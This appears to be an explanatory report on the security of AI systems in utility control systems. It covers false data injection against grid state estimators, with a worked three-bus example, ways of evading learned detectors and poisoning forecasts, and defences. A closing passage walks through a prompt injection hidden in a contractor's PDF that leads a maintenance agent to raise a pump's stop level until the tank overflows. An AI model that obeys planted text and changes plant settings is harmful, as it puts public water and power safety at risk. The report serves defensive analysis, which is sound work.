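# Cybersecurity of AI-connected critical infrastructure and the human misuse of AI

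## Industrial control systems and the AI connected to them

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger health, safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and hospitals. Industrial computers run much of it. They open valves, switch circuits and show operators what the equipment is doing. Utilities have for some years added AI to these systems, mostly statistical models that forecast demor detect unusual readings, and more recently language models that answer engineers' questions about alarms. People who attack utilities also have AI. How much this matters depends on how far AI can affect the computers and, through them, the equipment.

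### From the pump to the office

In a town's water system, for example, a sensor in the water tank converts the water level into an electrical signal. A cable carries the signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in a cabinet near the pump that fills the tank. Many times a second, the PLC runs a short program that reads the inputs, works through the logic and sets the outputs. The PLC starts the pump when the water falls below a set level and stops it when the water reaches a higher one. This loop runs without an operator, and it usually keeps running when the connection to the rest of the network fails.

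Operators monitor and control the pump through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. This software collects readings from all the PLCs, displays them on a screen, raises alarms and sends commands back to the PLCs. An operator can use the screen to start the pump or change the marks at which it starts and stops. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey published in 2023, reports that 93% of North American water utilities use SCADA. Copies of the readings go to a historian, a database that office staff use to plan maintenance and report to regulators.

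A circuit breaker in a substation is part of a similar chain. Instruments measure current and voltage on the line. A protective relay, which is a specialised controller, compares these readings with its settings and opens the breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. A remote terminal unit sends the readings to a control room, where an operator can open or close the same breaker from a screen. Software there combines thousands of such measurements into one picture of the grid.

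Everything from the sensor to the SCADA screen is operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards agency, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Its examples include industrial plant, building automation and transport systems. Email, billing and document storage are information technology (IT). OT and IT use many of the same components, but OT errors can be harder to undo. A water utility can reissue a wrong bill, but it cannot recall water that has left the plant with the wrong dose of chlorine.

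Engineers use the Purdue model to divide these systems into layers. Level 0 contains the sensor and the pump motor, level 1 the PLC, level 2 the SCADA screen, level 3 the systems that serve a whole site, such as the historian, and levels 4 and 5 the office and corporate networks. The model helps with segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to another. For example, an intruder with a billing clerk's password should still meet a barrier between levels 4 and 3. Real networks don't always follow the model. A vendor's remote-maintenance link, or a PLC with its own internet connection, lets an outsider reach the lower levels without going through the upper ones. Each such link enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can put data or commands into a system.

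An AI model adds connections to a control system, both to take readings from the lower levels and to deliver its output. The main safety questions are whether that output goes back down to the equipment and whether a person looks at it first.

### Why OT is hard to secure

The most obvious reason industrial control systems are vulnerable is their age. A utility replaces office laptops every few years but may expect a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a relay to last fifteen or twenty, so plants run equipment whose designers assumed that nobody outside the plant would ever reach it. The communication protocols reflect that assumption. Modbus, introduced in 1979 and still widely used, has no authentication in its original form, so a controller carries out any valid command it receives, whoever sent it. Newer versions of several protocols add authentication, but it helps only where the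 devices at both ends support it.

Patching is the standard remedy for security weaknesses in office computers, but it is harder in industrial control systems. Installing an update often requires restarting the controller and stopping the process it runs, and some plants stop only once a year. The vendor may also need to confirm that the update doesn't disrupt timing or safety functions. Known weaknesses can therefore remain unpatched for years.

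Operational technology (OT) staff put safety and availability ahead of secrecy. An office system can lock an account after a few wrong passwords, but in a control room the same measure could shut out the operator during an emergency. OT staff also have good reason to distrust security tools that might interrupt the process, since even an ordinary network scan can crash an old controller. NIST has a separate manual for OT systems, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023).

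Relief valves, mechanical stops and separate safety controllers limit the damage an attacker can do after getting into a PLC, and staff can often run equipment by hand. To cause harm, the attacker usually also needs to know the particular process.

Attackers were able to sabotage industrial control systems well before current AI. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, altered the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that drove uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, so that the machines spun at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. By a common estimate, it broke about a thousand centrifuges. In December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, leaving roughly 225,000 customers without power for several hours. A year later, malware that could send grid commands by itself cut off part of Kyiv for about an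 hour. The Ukrainian attacks mainly caused blackouts rather than equipment damage, and crews restored supply largely by hand. All three operations took skilled teams and long preparation, and none involved a language model.

### Four uses of AI

Utilities connect AI to this stack for four main purposes. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from security agencies in seven countries, predictive machine-learning models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. In outline:

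| Use | What it reads | What it can change | Typical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Past demand, weather, meter and battery readings | Nothing directly; people and scheduling software plan from its figures | 3, or 4 on exported data |
| Anomaly detection | Sensor and SCADA readings, equipment records, network traffic | Which alarms the operator sees | 1 to 3; 4 and 5 for network traffic |
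| Optimisation and dispatch | Forecasts, prices, the state of the equipment | Schedules and set-points, through an operator or directly | 2 and 3 |
| Language-model assistants and agents | Alarms, logs, manuals, grid models, typed questions | Text on a screen; with tools, also files, simulations and proposed settings | 4 and 5, with control-room trials on data from below |

Forecasting is the best established of these. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so its operator uses forecasts to decide in advance which power stations to have ready. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools in use at the Texas grid operator, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. One predicts the charge left in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can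 vary their demand. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour. Staff read the results on an internal web platform, and ERCOT's description mentions no connection between the tools and a generator. A bad forecast causes harm through the decisions people base on it, such as keeping too little generation in reserve.

Even a crude model can forecast electricity demand well on ordinary days. For *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the regional reliability body Texas RE, Dziho (2026) trained simple models on hourly Texas load from 2023 and 2024 and reported an average error of 480 megawatts, against peaks of 70,000 to 85,000. The models were a teaching example and used no weather data, so one should expect them to fail in a sudden freeze.

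An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags departures, such as a bearing that runs hot or a pipe that loses pressure at night. Most detectors work on data that SCADA or the historian has gathered, though CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves. Lists of deployments can be unreliable. ERCOT's review, for example, includes market anomaly detection among the techniques it has "already deployed", then describes the tool as still in development. Staff meanwhile rely on fixed rules, under which some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Such errors can affect more than prices, because ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to faulty input to the program that dispatches generators.

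Detectors can miss real faults or raise false alarms. In another of Dziho's teaching examples, a model identified 16 of the 21 points at risk of abnormal voltage on a test network and wrongly flagged 2 of the 24 healthy points. Operators get no warning of a missed fault, and frequent false alarms lead them to ignore alerts.

Optimisation is the use of AI closest to the equipment. It includes dispatch in electricity (deciding which generators run and at what output) and setting pump schedules and chemical doses in water. Machine learning has made little visible progress in live dispatch so far. ERCOT lists it only as a possible way to speed up one power-flow calculation, which is slow enough that staff have to limit the studies they run in real time. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) ran a competition on data from the Irish power system to test whether AI could speed up a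 related computation, choosing which plants to switch on, without losing accuracy. An operator who approves each schedule can catch a bad one, but an optimiser that writes set-points straight into SCADA removes that check. It is unknown how many utilities allow this, and the industry surveys below do not include a count.

Language models are the newest type of AI in control rooms. EPRI's alarm assistant, aLLarMa, lets an operator ask in plain English which alarms matter at a substation, and returns a table, a diagram and an explanation. EPRI calls its online version early-stage. The assistant keeps operational data separate from the language model and can run on a local server with no internet connection, which removes one path for an intruder. EPRI also offers a version in a private cloud that calls outside models. It claims that built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" but gives no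 test results, so the claim deserves some doubt. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions, so the assistant now advises operators on alarms as well as describing them.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. With EPRI's planning assistant, Raphson, an engineer states an objective and approves a scope of work, and a group of agents then sets up simulations, runs them and writes the report. EPRI also has a protection agent, whose listed tasks include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings. This is planning work on models of the grid, and EPRI labels the protection trials as experiments. But relay settings determine when real breakers open, so an error in a study could later reach a substation if the engineers who review it don't catch it. NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes a virtual assistant for control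 room operators, which the US national laboratory is developing on top of a simulator of the western North American grid. ERCOT names advice on cutting off customers in an emergency as a potential use of language models, but warns in the same review that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

### How widely utilities use them

Company-wide surveys show high AI adoption. In an S&P Global survey, 35% of energy and utility companies reported that generative AI was fully integrated across the organisation, and 27% reported the same for agents. Only 23% did so for pattern recognition, which includes much forecasting and anomaly detection. That order would be very strange for control rooms, so the figures more likely reflect chatbots and office software. They provide little information about which AI systems can reach a PLC.

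*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reports a survey of 366 large US water utilities that received 49 valid responses. Twelve utilities had used AI, all in experiments, manual analysis or partial integration, and none had a full-scale installation in continuous use. One respondent wrote that a water system "should never be 'set on automatic'". By the usual formula, a sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points, and the low response rate adds further doubt. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is best read as a historical record.

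There are few newer figures for the water sector. The American Water Works Association's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents to the association's late-2025 survey expected some positive impact from generative AI, and 49% said they had no policy to govern its use. The article doesn't report what share of utilities use the technology. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), which draws on input from 100 professionals, describes AI adoption as "almost nonexistent".

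For electricity, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. ERCOT, a large grid operator, routinely uses AI for forecasting, and Dziho lists equipment monitoring and drone inspection of lines among real uses at utilities. Language models in control rooms are still limited to demonstrations and trials. Both sectors lack data on the share of utilities in which an AI system can write to a controller, broken down by use and network level. This figure would matter most for security.

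### Three routes to harm

An attack on an AI system targets the utility's own model. The attacker changes the measurements that a forecasting or monitoring model reads (false data injection) or plants text that a language model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Neither method requires the attacker to use AI. The damage depends more on what the model can change (third column of the table above) than on how sophisticated the model is.

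Attackers can use an AI model to write code, explain an unfamiliar controller or sort through stolen files. The victim may own no AI at all, so a small water utility with a thirty-year-old PLC is not protected by having avoided it. The important measure is uplift, which is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Expert teams carried out Stuxnet and the attacks that caused the Ukrainian blackouts without AI, so evidence that AI let a novice do something comparable would matter far more than evidence that it saved an expert a little time.

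AI can also cause harm without an attacker. A model may give a wrong answer because conditions differ from its training data, as when a forecasting model trained only on mild winters is used in a severe one. An agent with access to tools may also take an action that nobody requested. Dziho likewise lists cybersecurity vulnerabilities, data issues, algorithmic errors and misuse as separate AI risks for the electricity industry.

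Two terms apply to all of these routes. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using AI. Autonomous AI behaviour is harmful action that an AI system takes without any person asking for or intending it. A bad forecast is an ordinary technical failure, of a kind utilities have long experience with. It fits neither definition because nobody intended harm and the model took no action.

An AI agent hijacked by an outsider is hard to classify. Suppose a utility lets an agent adjust pump schedules, and someone slips it an instruction to run the tank dry. This counts as misuse because a person intended the harm and used an AI to cause it. But the AI belongs to the victim, acts with permissions the victim granted, and does something its operators never wanted. In the SCADA log, it may look the same as an agent that went wrong by itself. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the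 agent read before it acted, as well as the commands it sent. An incident can also combine misuse with autonomous behaviour. If a person directs an agent at one target and it goes on to attack others unasked, the attack the person ordered is misuse and the additional attacks are autonomous behaviour.

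## False data fed to the models that run a power grid

In a grid control room, a program called the state estimator combines measurements into one picture of the grid. Contingency analysis uses this picture to calculate what would happen if a line or a generator failed, and dispatch programs use it to schedule the generators. In 2009, researchers showed that an attacker can falsify the measurements to make this picture wrong without setting off the estimator's own alarm. Machine learning has since given utilities new ways to detect such attacks, but it has also added models that false data can mislead.

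### How the estimator works

Engineers draw a grid as lines and buses. A bus is a connection point, roughly a substation, where lines meet generators or customers. The state of the grid is the voltage at every bus. Grid voltage alternates, so each bus has a voltage magnitude and an angle, which measures how far its cycle runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. Power flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ. Anyone who knows all the magnitudes and angles can calculate every flow.

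Ordinary meters don't measure angles. They measure flows on lines, power entering or leaving at buses, and voltage magnitudes, all with small errors. The simplest version of the problem, the DC model, treats the magnitudes as fixed and the flows as proportional to angle differences. It relates the readings to the state by

z = Hx + e

where z lists the m meter readings, x the n unknown angles and e the meter errors. H is a table of numbers, with m rows and n columns, that depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. There are more readings than unknowns, and because of the errors the readings never agree exactly. The estimator therefore picks the state that fits them best, by weighted least squares:

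x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives accurate meters more weight. Each of its diagonal entries is one divided by the variance of that meter's error.

Engineers also use the surplus readings for a check called bad data detection. Multiplying H by the estimate x̂ gives the readings that the meters should have produced if x̂ were right. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the real readings and these. A broken meter's readings are inconsistent with those of its neighbours and make the residual large, so the software raises an alarm when the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the weighted square of that length follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can then set the threshold for whatever false-alarm rate they will accept, commonly 5% in the studies below.

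### False readings that agree with each other

The alarm rests on the assumption that wrong readings contradict the rest. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can break this assumption. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the readings, and chooses them so that a = Hc for some list of angle errors c. The false readings are then exactly what the meters would show if the true state were x + c. The estimator returns x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

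z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before the attack. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the attack leaves the tested quantity unchanged. The attacker also chooses c freely, so within this model the error in the estimate can be of any size.

A grid of three buses, with a line between each pair, is enough to show this. Each line has a susceptance of one, so its flow equals the angle at the sending end minus the angle at the receiving end. Bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the three line meters have equal weight. The true flows are 0.10 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.20 from bus 1 to bus 3, and 0.10 from bus 2 to bus 3, or 10, 20 and 10 megawatts if one unit stands for 100 megawatts. Bus 1 supplies 0.30, bus 2 uses nothing and bus 3 uses 0.30. The three flows depend on only two unknown angles, so the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 must equal the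 flow from 1 to 3.

| | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Norm of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One false reading | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.052 |
| Flows estimated from it | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 | |
| Two matching false readings | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the attacker adds 0.09 to the reading on line 1–2 and leaves the others unchanged, the readings miss the condition by 0.09. Least squares spreads the discrepancy over all three lines, so each reading ends up 0.03 away from its estimate, and the residual has a norm of √(3 × 0.03²), about 0.052. With a typical meter error of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.020, so the residual exceeds it and triggers the alarm.

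If the attacker also lowers the reading on line 2–3 by 0.09, the readings satisfy the condition exactly and the residual is zero. The changes (0.09, 0, −0.09) equal Hc for an error of −0.09 in the angle at bus 2. The operator now sees a nonexistent customer using 0.18 at bus 2. Line 2–3 appears to carry 0.01, although it actually carries 0.10. If that line can safely carry 0.12, the dispatch program will calculate spare capacity of 0.11 when the line has only 0.02 left.

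This version has a flaw for the attacker because it makes bus 1 appear to generate 0.39, while staff at the power station there know that it is producing 0.30. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) describes a variant called load redistribution, in which the false loads add up to the true total. In the three-bus grid, readings of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.00 do this. The residual is again zero, and the operator's screen shows half of bus 3's demand moved to bus 2, with generation still at 0.30.

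### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know H, meaning the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines, and be able to change particular readings before they reach the estimator. Liu and colleagues (2009) call both requirements strong. Utilities usually keep the configuration secret, although maps and satellite photographs reveal part of it. The attacker can tamper with the meters themselves or with the data on its way to the control centre.

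The number of meters an attacker needs depends heavily on which ones they control. An attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct a hidden attack, even with the worst possible selection. That means any two meters in the three-bus grid and 824 in the largest grid the 2009 paper tested, a public research model with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. An attacker who can choose the meters needs only 4 at the larger grid's weakest spot, and about 10 in most cases to put a specific error into one specific angle. An attacker who controls a random 30% of the meters finds a workable combination about 60% of the time on this grid and about 10% of the time on a 118-bus grid.

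All these results use the DC model. Real power flows follow the nonlinear equations of alternating current (the AC model), so the attacker has to add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the measurements, where h stands for those equations. This change depends on the grid's state at that moment as well as its layout. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* that an attack designed for the DC model will generally trigger an AC estimator's alarm. Demonstrations on the DC model therefore make the attack look easier than it is.

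An intruder who can rewrite data inside a control centre may also be able to send commands from it, and opening a breaker is simpler than calculating what false data to inject. False data is therefore attractive mainly to an attacker who can alter measurements but not operate controls, or who wants the operators to take the damaging action themselves and then look for the cause in the wrong place.

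### Detectors that learn, and ways around them

A hidden attack leaves the residual unchanged but still produces an unusual state, such as heavy demand at a substation that is normally quiet at that hour. A classifier trained on many normal and falsified snapshots can learn to spot this. The attacker can respond with an adversarial input, a small extra change that changes the classifier's output from "attack" to "normal". This method comes from image recognition, where the attacker can alter any pixel. On a grid, the extra change must also have the form Hc, or the ordinary alarm will catch it, and it must not undo the error the attacker wanted to cause. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes from a comparison that perturbations that work well on image classifiers may fail on grid detectors because of these constraints.

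In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows the neural network completely and can falsify up to half of the state variables. On test grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses, they computed the smallest change that got past both the network and the residual alarm. Their defence trains a pool of different networks that vote on each snapshot, and it replaces the pool at intervals. They reasoned that an input built to fool one network will seldom fool most of the others. The defence detected up to 94.2% of the adversarial attacks.

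Accuracy passed 99% when Chen and colleagues also changed the grid. Some lines carry devices that can adjust their reactance, the property that governs how much power flows for a given angle difference. Adjusting it turns H into a new matrix H′, which false data computed as Hc will generally no longer fit. The grid then costs more to run, though the increase was small in the simulations. The defence works only while the attacker's information is out of date. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that a change every few hours is enough, but that might not hold against an intruder with permanent access to the control centre.

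Hoque and colleagues got a much worse result for the defender. They trained a random forest detector, in which 300 decision trees vote, on 1,200 normal and 1,200 falsified snapshots of a 14-bus grid. Their simulated attacker could see the detector's suspicion score and used it to search for a harmful false state that would score low. In each of eight rounds, the search generated variations that obeyed the DC flow equations and kept the one with the lowest score. The detector caught 26% of the attacks. Retraining it on examples of this evasion raised that to 53%, but made it somewhat less accurate on ordinary data. A detector that misses about half of the attacks has some value as one signal among several, but operators could not rely on it.

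Both studies assume the attacker has a great deal of information. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026; a different Liu from the 2009 paper) assumes much less. Its attacker sits between the substations and the control centre, can replace all the readings, and has old SCADA records but no model of the grid. A neural network trained on those records generates plausible readings. The standard alarm caught between 1% and 5% of these attacks on 14-bus and 118-bus AC grids, which is about its false-alarm rate on normal data. Classifiers trained on the older a = Hc type of attack also did poorly, and some caught none of the attacks.

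The generated readings tend to contain too little random error, because a network trained to reproduce measurements learns the regular part of the data but can't predict each meter's error. On the 14-bus grid, with 68 readings and 27 unknowns, the weighted square of the residual has a median of about 40 in normal operation, and the alarm sounds above 56.9. For the three kinds of generated attack, the medians were between 1.9 and 10. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold, which the standard alarm lacks, and caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 4% and no examples of attacks to learn from. They also tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by stopping the network's training early, while its output was still noisy. Whenever this produced attacks good enough to evade the ordinary alarm, the two-sided test still caught at least 73% of them.

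A follow-up by the same team, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), measured how much such an attack can distort estimates of power flow. On the worst-affected line of the 14-bus grid, the estimated flow was off by a median of 4.9 megawatts, about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation. In one case in twenty, the error exceeded 14.5 megawatts, about half of the flow. The follow-up also tested the effect of switching a line in or out. This had reduced a detector trained on raw measurements to an F1 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with missed attacks and false alarms. A rule based on the residual alone, trained on one layout, kept a mean F1 above 0.98 on other layouts of four test grids.

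I expect the next attacker to add the missing noise to the generated readings. Random errors of the right size should raise the residual to its normal level, but neither paper tests this. The October paper treats attackers who adapt to the defence as out of scope, and the follow-up lists noise-aware attackers as future work.

### Forecasts and learned dispatch

False data can reach the models that forecast demand as well as state estimation, which describes the grid's present condition. An attacker can change a forecasting model's inputs when it makes a forecast, or corrupt the records it learns from, an attack known as poisoning.

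*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines an attacker who alters some of the external inputs to a forecasting server. The attacker can query the forecasting model and see its answers but knows nothing about its algorithm or parameters. The study traces the resulting forecast error into the plan for restoring a local grid after an outage, when a forecast that underestimates demand could lead staff to reconnect more customers than the weakened grid can supply.

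Even a simple forecasting model can be poisoned with false data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates such attacks on a standard forecasting benchmark, an ordinary multiple regression. In one version, the attacker picks a random share of past load values and raises each by a fixed percentage. If 20% of the records are 50% too high, a least-squares fit comes out about 10% too high on average, and the utility pays for generation it doesn't need. The study's remedy is a fitting method that gives little weight to outlying records, which should work best when the false values are few and large.

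Optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest safe output for every generator, takes time on a large grid. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes surrogate models, which learn to predict generator settings from measured demand without solving the equations. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) examines how poisoned demand data affects these models. The attacker keeps each change small enough to avoid attention and aims for generator outputs that are higher than necessary. The trained model's settings can then cost too much or break the grid's operating limits. A poisoned surrogate keeps producing bad settings after the attacker has left, until somebody retrains it on clean data, whereas a conventional solver would produce bad schedules only while it was receiving false demand data.

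Learned controllers are vulnerable to false data too. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested attacks on a voltage controller, trained by trial and error, in a 123-bus model of a distribution network. A crude one-step attack lowered the controller's overall score the most, but a more careful multi-step attack pushed voltages outside their limits far more often. A utility that monitored only the score would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. As a defence, the study included measurements altered by attacks in the controller's training.

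### From test grids to real ones

All the attacks above took place in simulation. The IEEE test grids are public models that let researchers compare results. The largest used here has 300 buses, far fewer than a real interconnection. Chen and colleagues generated their data by varying each load at random between 80% and 120% of its normal value. The 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues used load profiles from real grids but scaled them to the test systems and added artificial noise.

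The two-sided test assumes that the meters' errors are independent. When Liu and colleagues introduced correlations between the meters' errors, the F1 score of a version calibrated only on normal data fell from about 0.96 to 0.64. Real meters can share a clock, a calibration fault or a communication link, so some correlation is likely. A utility would have to measure this correlation before trusting the published detection rates.

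Hoque and colleagues found that the way researchers split their data can also make detectors look more accurate than they are. On a public dataset that pairs network traffic with electrical measurements, a detector reached an F1 of 0.96 when they shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Neighbouring half-second windows are nearly identical, so shuffling puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. When they trained on the earlier part of each recording and tested on the last quarter, the score fell to 0.80. Even that may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording, and a model can learn to recognise the recording rather than the attack. Four other kinds of model also lost accuracy on a similar time-ordered test.

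Simulations also make attacks look easier than they are, because the simulated attacker can change every reading it needs at the same instant. A real attacker has to keep hundreds of false values consistent as demand changes and lines are switched in and out. Operators can also check readings with power stations and neighbouring utilities, which have their own meters.

No confirmed case of a false data injection attack on a grid's state estimator appears to be public. The attackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts, which papers in this field often cite, didn't need to deceive an estimator. Stuxnet is a closer example because it hid its sabotage behind normal readings, though only at a single enrichment plant. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack is designed to set off no alarm. However, billing meters and power-station logs would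 still hold the true values, and engineers investigating the effects of a large error would probably discover it.

### When many devices move at once

A wrong estimate or forecast harms the grid only through what people or machines do with it. It can lead them to overload a line, as in the three-bus example. It can also cause many devices controlled by the same model, such as home batteries, car chargers or the computers in data centres, to suddenly change how much power they draw or supply.

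When generation and demand don't match, the difference comes out of the rotating mass of the generators, which speed up or slow down, and the grid's frequency moves with them. The initial rate of change is

f₀ΔP / (2TS)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the imbalance in power and S the rated capacity of the system. T is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply the system's full rated output.

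In this example, which uses round figures for hypothetical grids, the imbalance is 1,500 megawatts at 60 hertz and T is 4 seconds. In a large grid with a capacity of 500,000 megawatts, the frequency starts to move at about 0.02 hertz per second, which leaves power stations time to respond. In a small, isolated grid with a capacity of 10,000 megawatts, it starts to move at about 1.1 hertz per second. If chargers switching on caused the imbalance, the small grid's frequency would fall by half a hertz in less than half a second, to near the level at which many grids begin to disconnect customers automatically.

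About 214,000 car chargers, at 7 kilowatts each, draw 1,500 megawatts. If home batteries of 5 kilowatts were used instead, 150,000 would be enough, because each one changes the load by 10 kilowatts when it switches from charging to discharging.

Data centres have already produced an imbalance of this size by accident. *Incident Review* (2025), published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes what happened when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line on the evening of 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load dropped off the grid in the part of Virginia served by the utility Dominion, although the utility had disconnected none of it. Many data centres count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three within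 a minute, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off together at the third dip. That load had to be reconnected by hand and stayed off the grid for hours.

The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. NERC judged that neither the frequency rise nor the voltage rise threatened reliability, though operators had to switch off equipment to bring the voltage down. The load disconnected in stages, so the peak can't be used to test the formula, but such a small rise is consistent with a very large grid.

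A bigger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the regional grid that includes Virginia, a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line, and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load transferred to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 megawatts of load, to leave the grid as well. Demand across PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Six days earlier, the US energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads. Rules on how large a disturbance the loads must stay connected through will probably not arrive until 2027.

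Neither event was an attack. The data centres reacted together because their protection systems had similar settings, and a shared model that sends the same wrong command to many sites would have a similar effect. The two events suggest that in a grid as large as the eastern American one, an attacker would have to shift well over 3,800 megawatts to cause a frequency emergency. Much smaller shifts would cause local voltage problems or trouble on an island grid.

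### Defences

In the three-bus grid, protecting the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3 is enough to stop every hidden attack. Those two readings determine both unknown angles, so any false value on line 2–3 shows up in the residual. In general, full protection requires one well-placed secure meter for each unknown, which means 299 of the 1,122 meters on the 300-bus test grid. Chen and colleagues note that hardware upgrades such as encryption are expensive. A utility with a limited budget should start with the weak spots where four false readings are enough for a hidden attack.

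Redundant measurements make an attack take more work. If the three-bus grid also had a meter at each bus, an attacker would have to falsify five readings instead of two to hide the same error. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, give another independent check. But the extra readings need to travel by a different route, because an intruder on the only link to the control centre can change them along with everything else.

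Checks based on physics cost less because they use data the utility already has. One is the lower threshold on the residual, which adds less than a microsecond to each estimate. Another compares each new estimate with the recent trend, but Hoque and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade it by introducing the error slowly, because the trend adapts to the error. They therefore tested a check that measures how far the estimated state is from the combinations of voltages that normally occur, regardless of how slowly it changed. On a 118-bus AC grid, this check caught every attack that grew by 0.05 degrees per time step. When attacks grew by 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48% of them, while the trend check caught 14%. An attacker who coordinates errors at several buses can still keep the estimated state close to normal combinations.

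Monitoring network traffic is a poor way to detect false data. When Hoque and colleagues examined real traffic in a protocol that grid operators use, a detector that used only the pattern of messages caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disturbed the pattern, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages.

Some false data will get through, so the last defence is to limit what a model can do with it. Before a learned dispatch model's settings take effect, ordinary power-flow software can check that they keep every line and voltage within limits. That check needs measurements the attacker hasn't changed, or it will approve a dangerous setting based on the same false data that misled the model. A fixed limit on how much power a command can shift doesn't depend on the measurements. In the small grid above, keeping the initial rate of frequency change below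 0.5 hertz per second means that no single command may shift more than about 670 megawatts. The limit has to apply to the total, because 214,000 chargers can each stay within their own limits and still shift 1,500 megawatts together. It also has to be enforced by a separate controller that the model cannot reprogram.

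## A language-model agent connected to plant equipment

An attacker who wants to mislead a forecasting model has to falsify numbers. A language-model agent also reads manuals, work tickets and emails, so an attacker may be able to steer it with a single sentence planted in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose the water utility with the tank and pump installs a maintenance assistant that reads manuals, tickets and alarms. The assistant can use the utility's software to look up readings, open work orders and change the water levels at which the pump starts and stops.

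### From a document to a pump

A contractor's inspection report arrives as a PDF, and the ticketing system attaches it to the pump's record. Someone has added an instruction, hidden from human readers, for any AI that processes the file to set a new stop level. Nothing happens until an engineer asks the assistant why the pump raised an alarm. The software around the model then fetches the ticket and its attachments and combines them with the engineer's question and the developer's instructions into one block of text, and the model generates a reply to the whole block.

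Part of that reply can be a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and the values to give it. An ordinary program looks for such text and runs the function. If the injection works, the reply contains a sensible summary of the alarm and a call that raises the stop level above the rim of the tank. The program runs the call under the assistant's login. SCADA accepts the change because that login has permission, and the PLC accepts it because many plant protocols don't check who sent a command. The pump then runs until the tank overflows. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the PLC, and the log shows a valid change from an authorised account.

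### Why a patch doesn't remove the problem

SQL injection, an old attack on websites, looks similar. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text, whatever it says.

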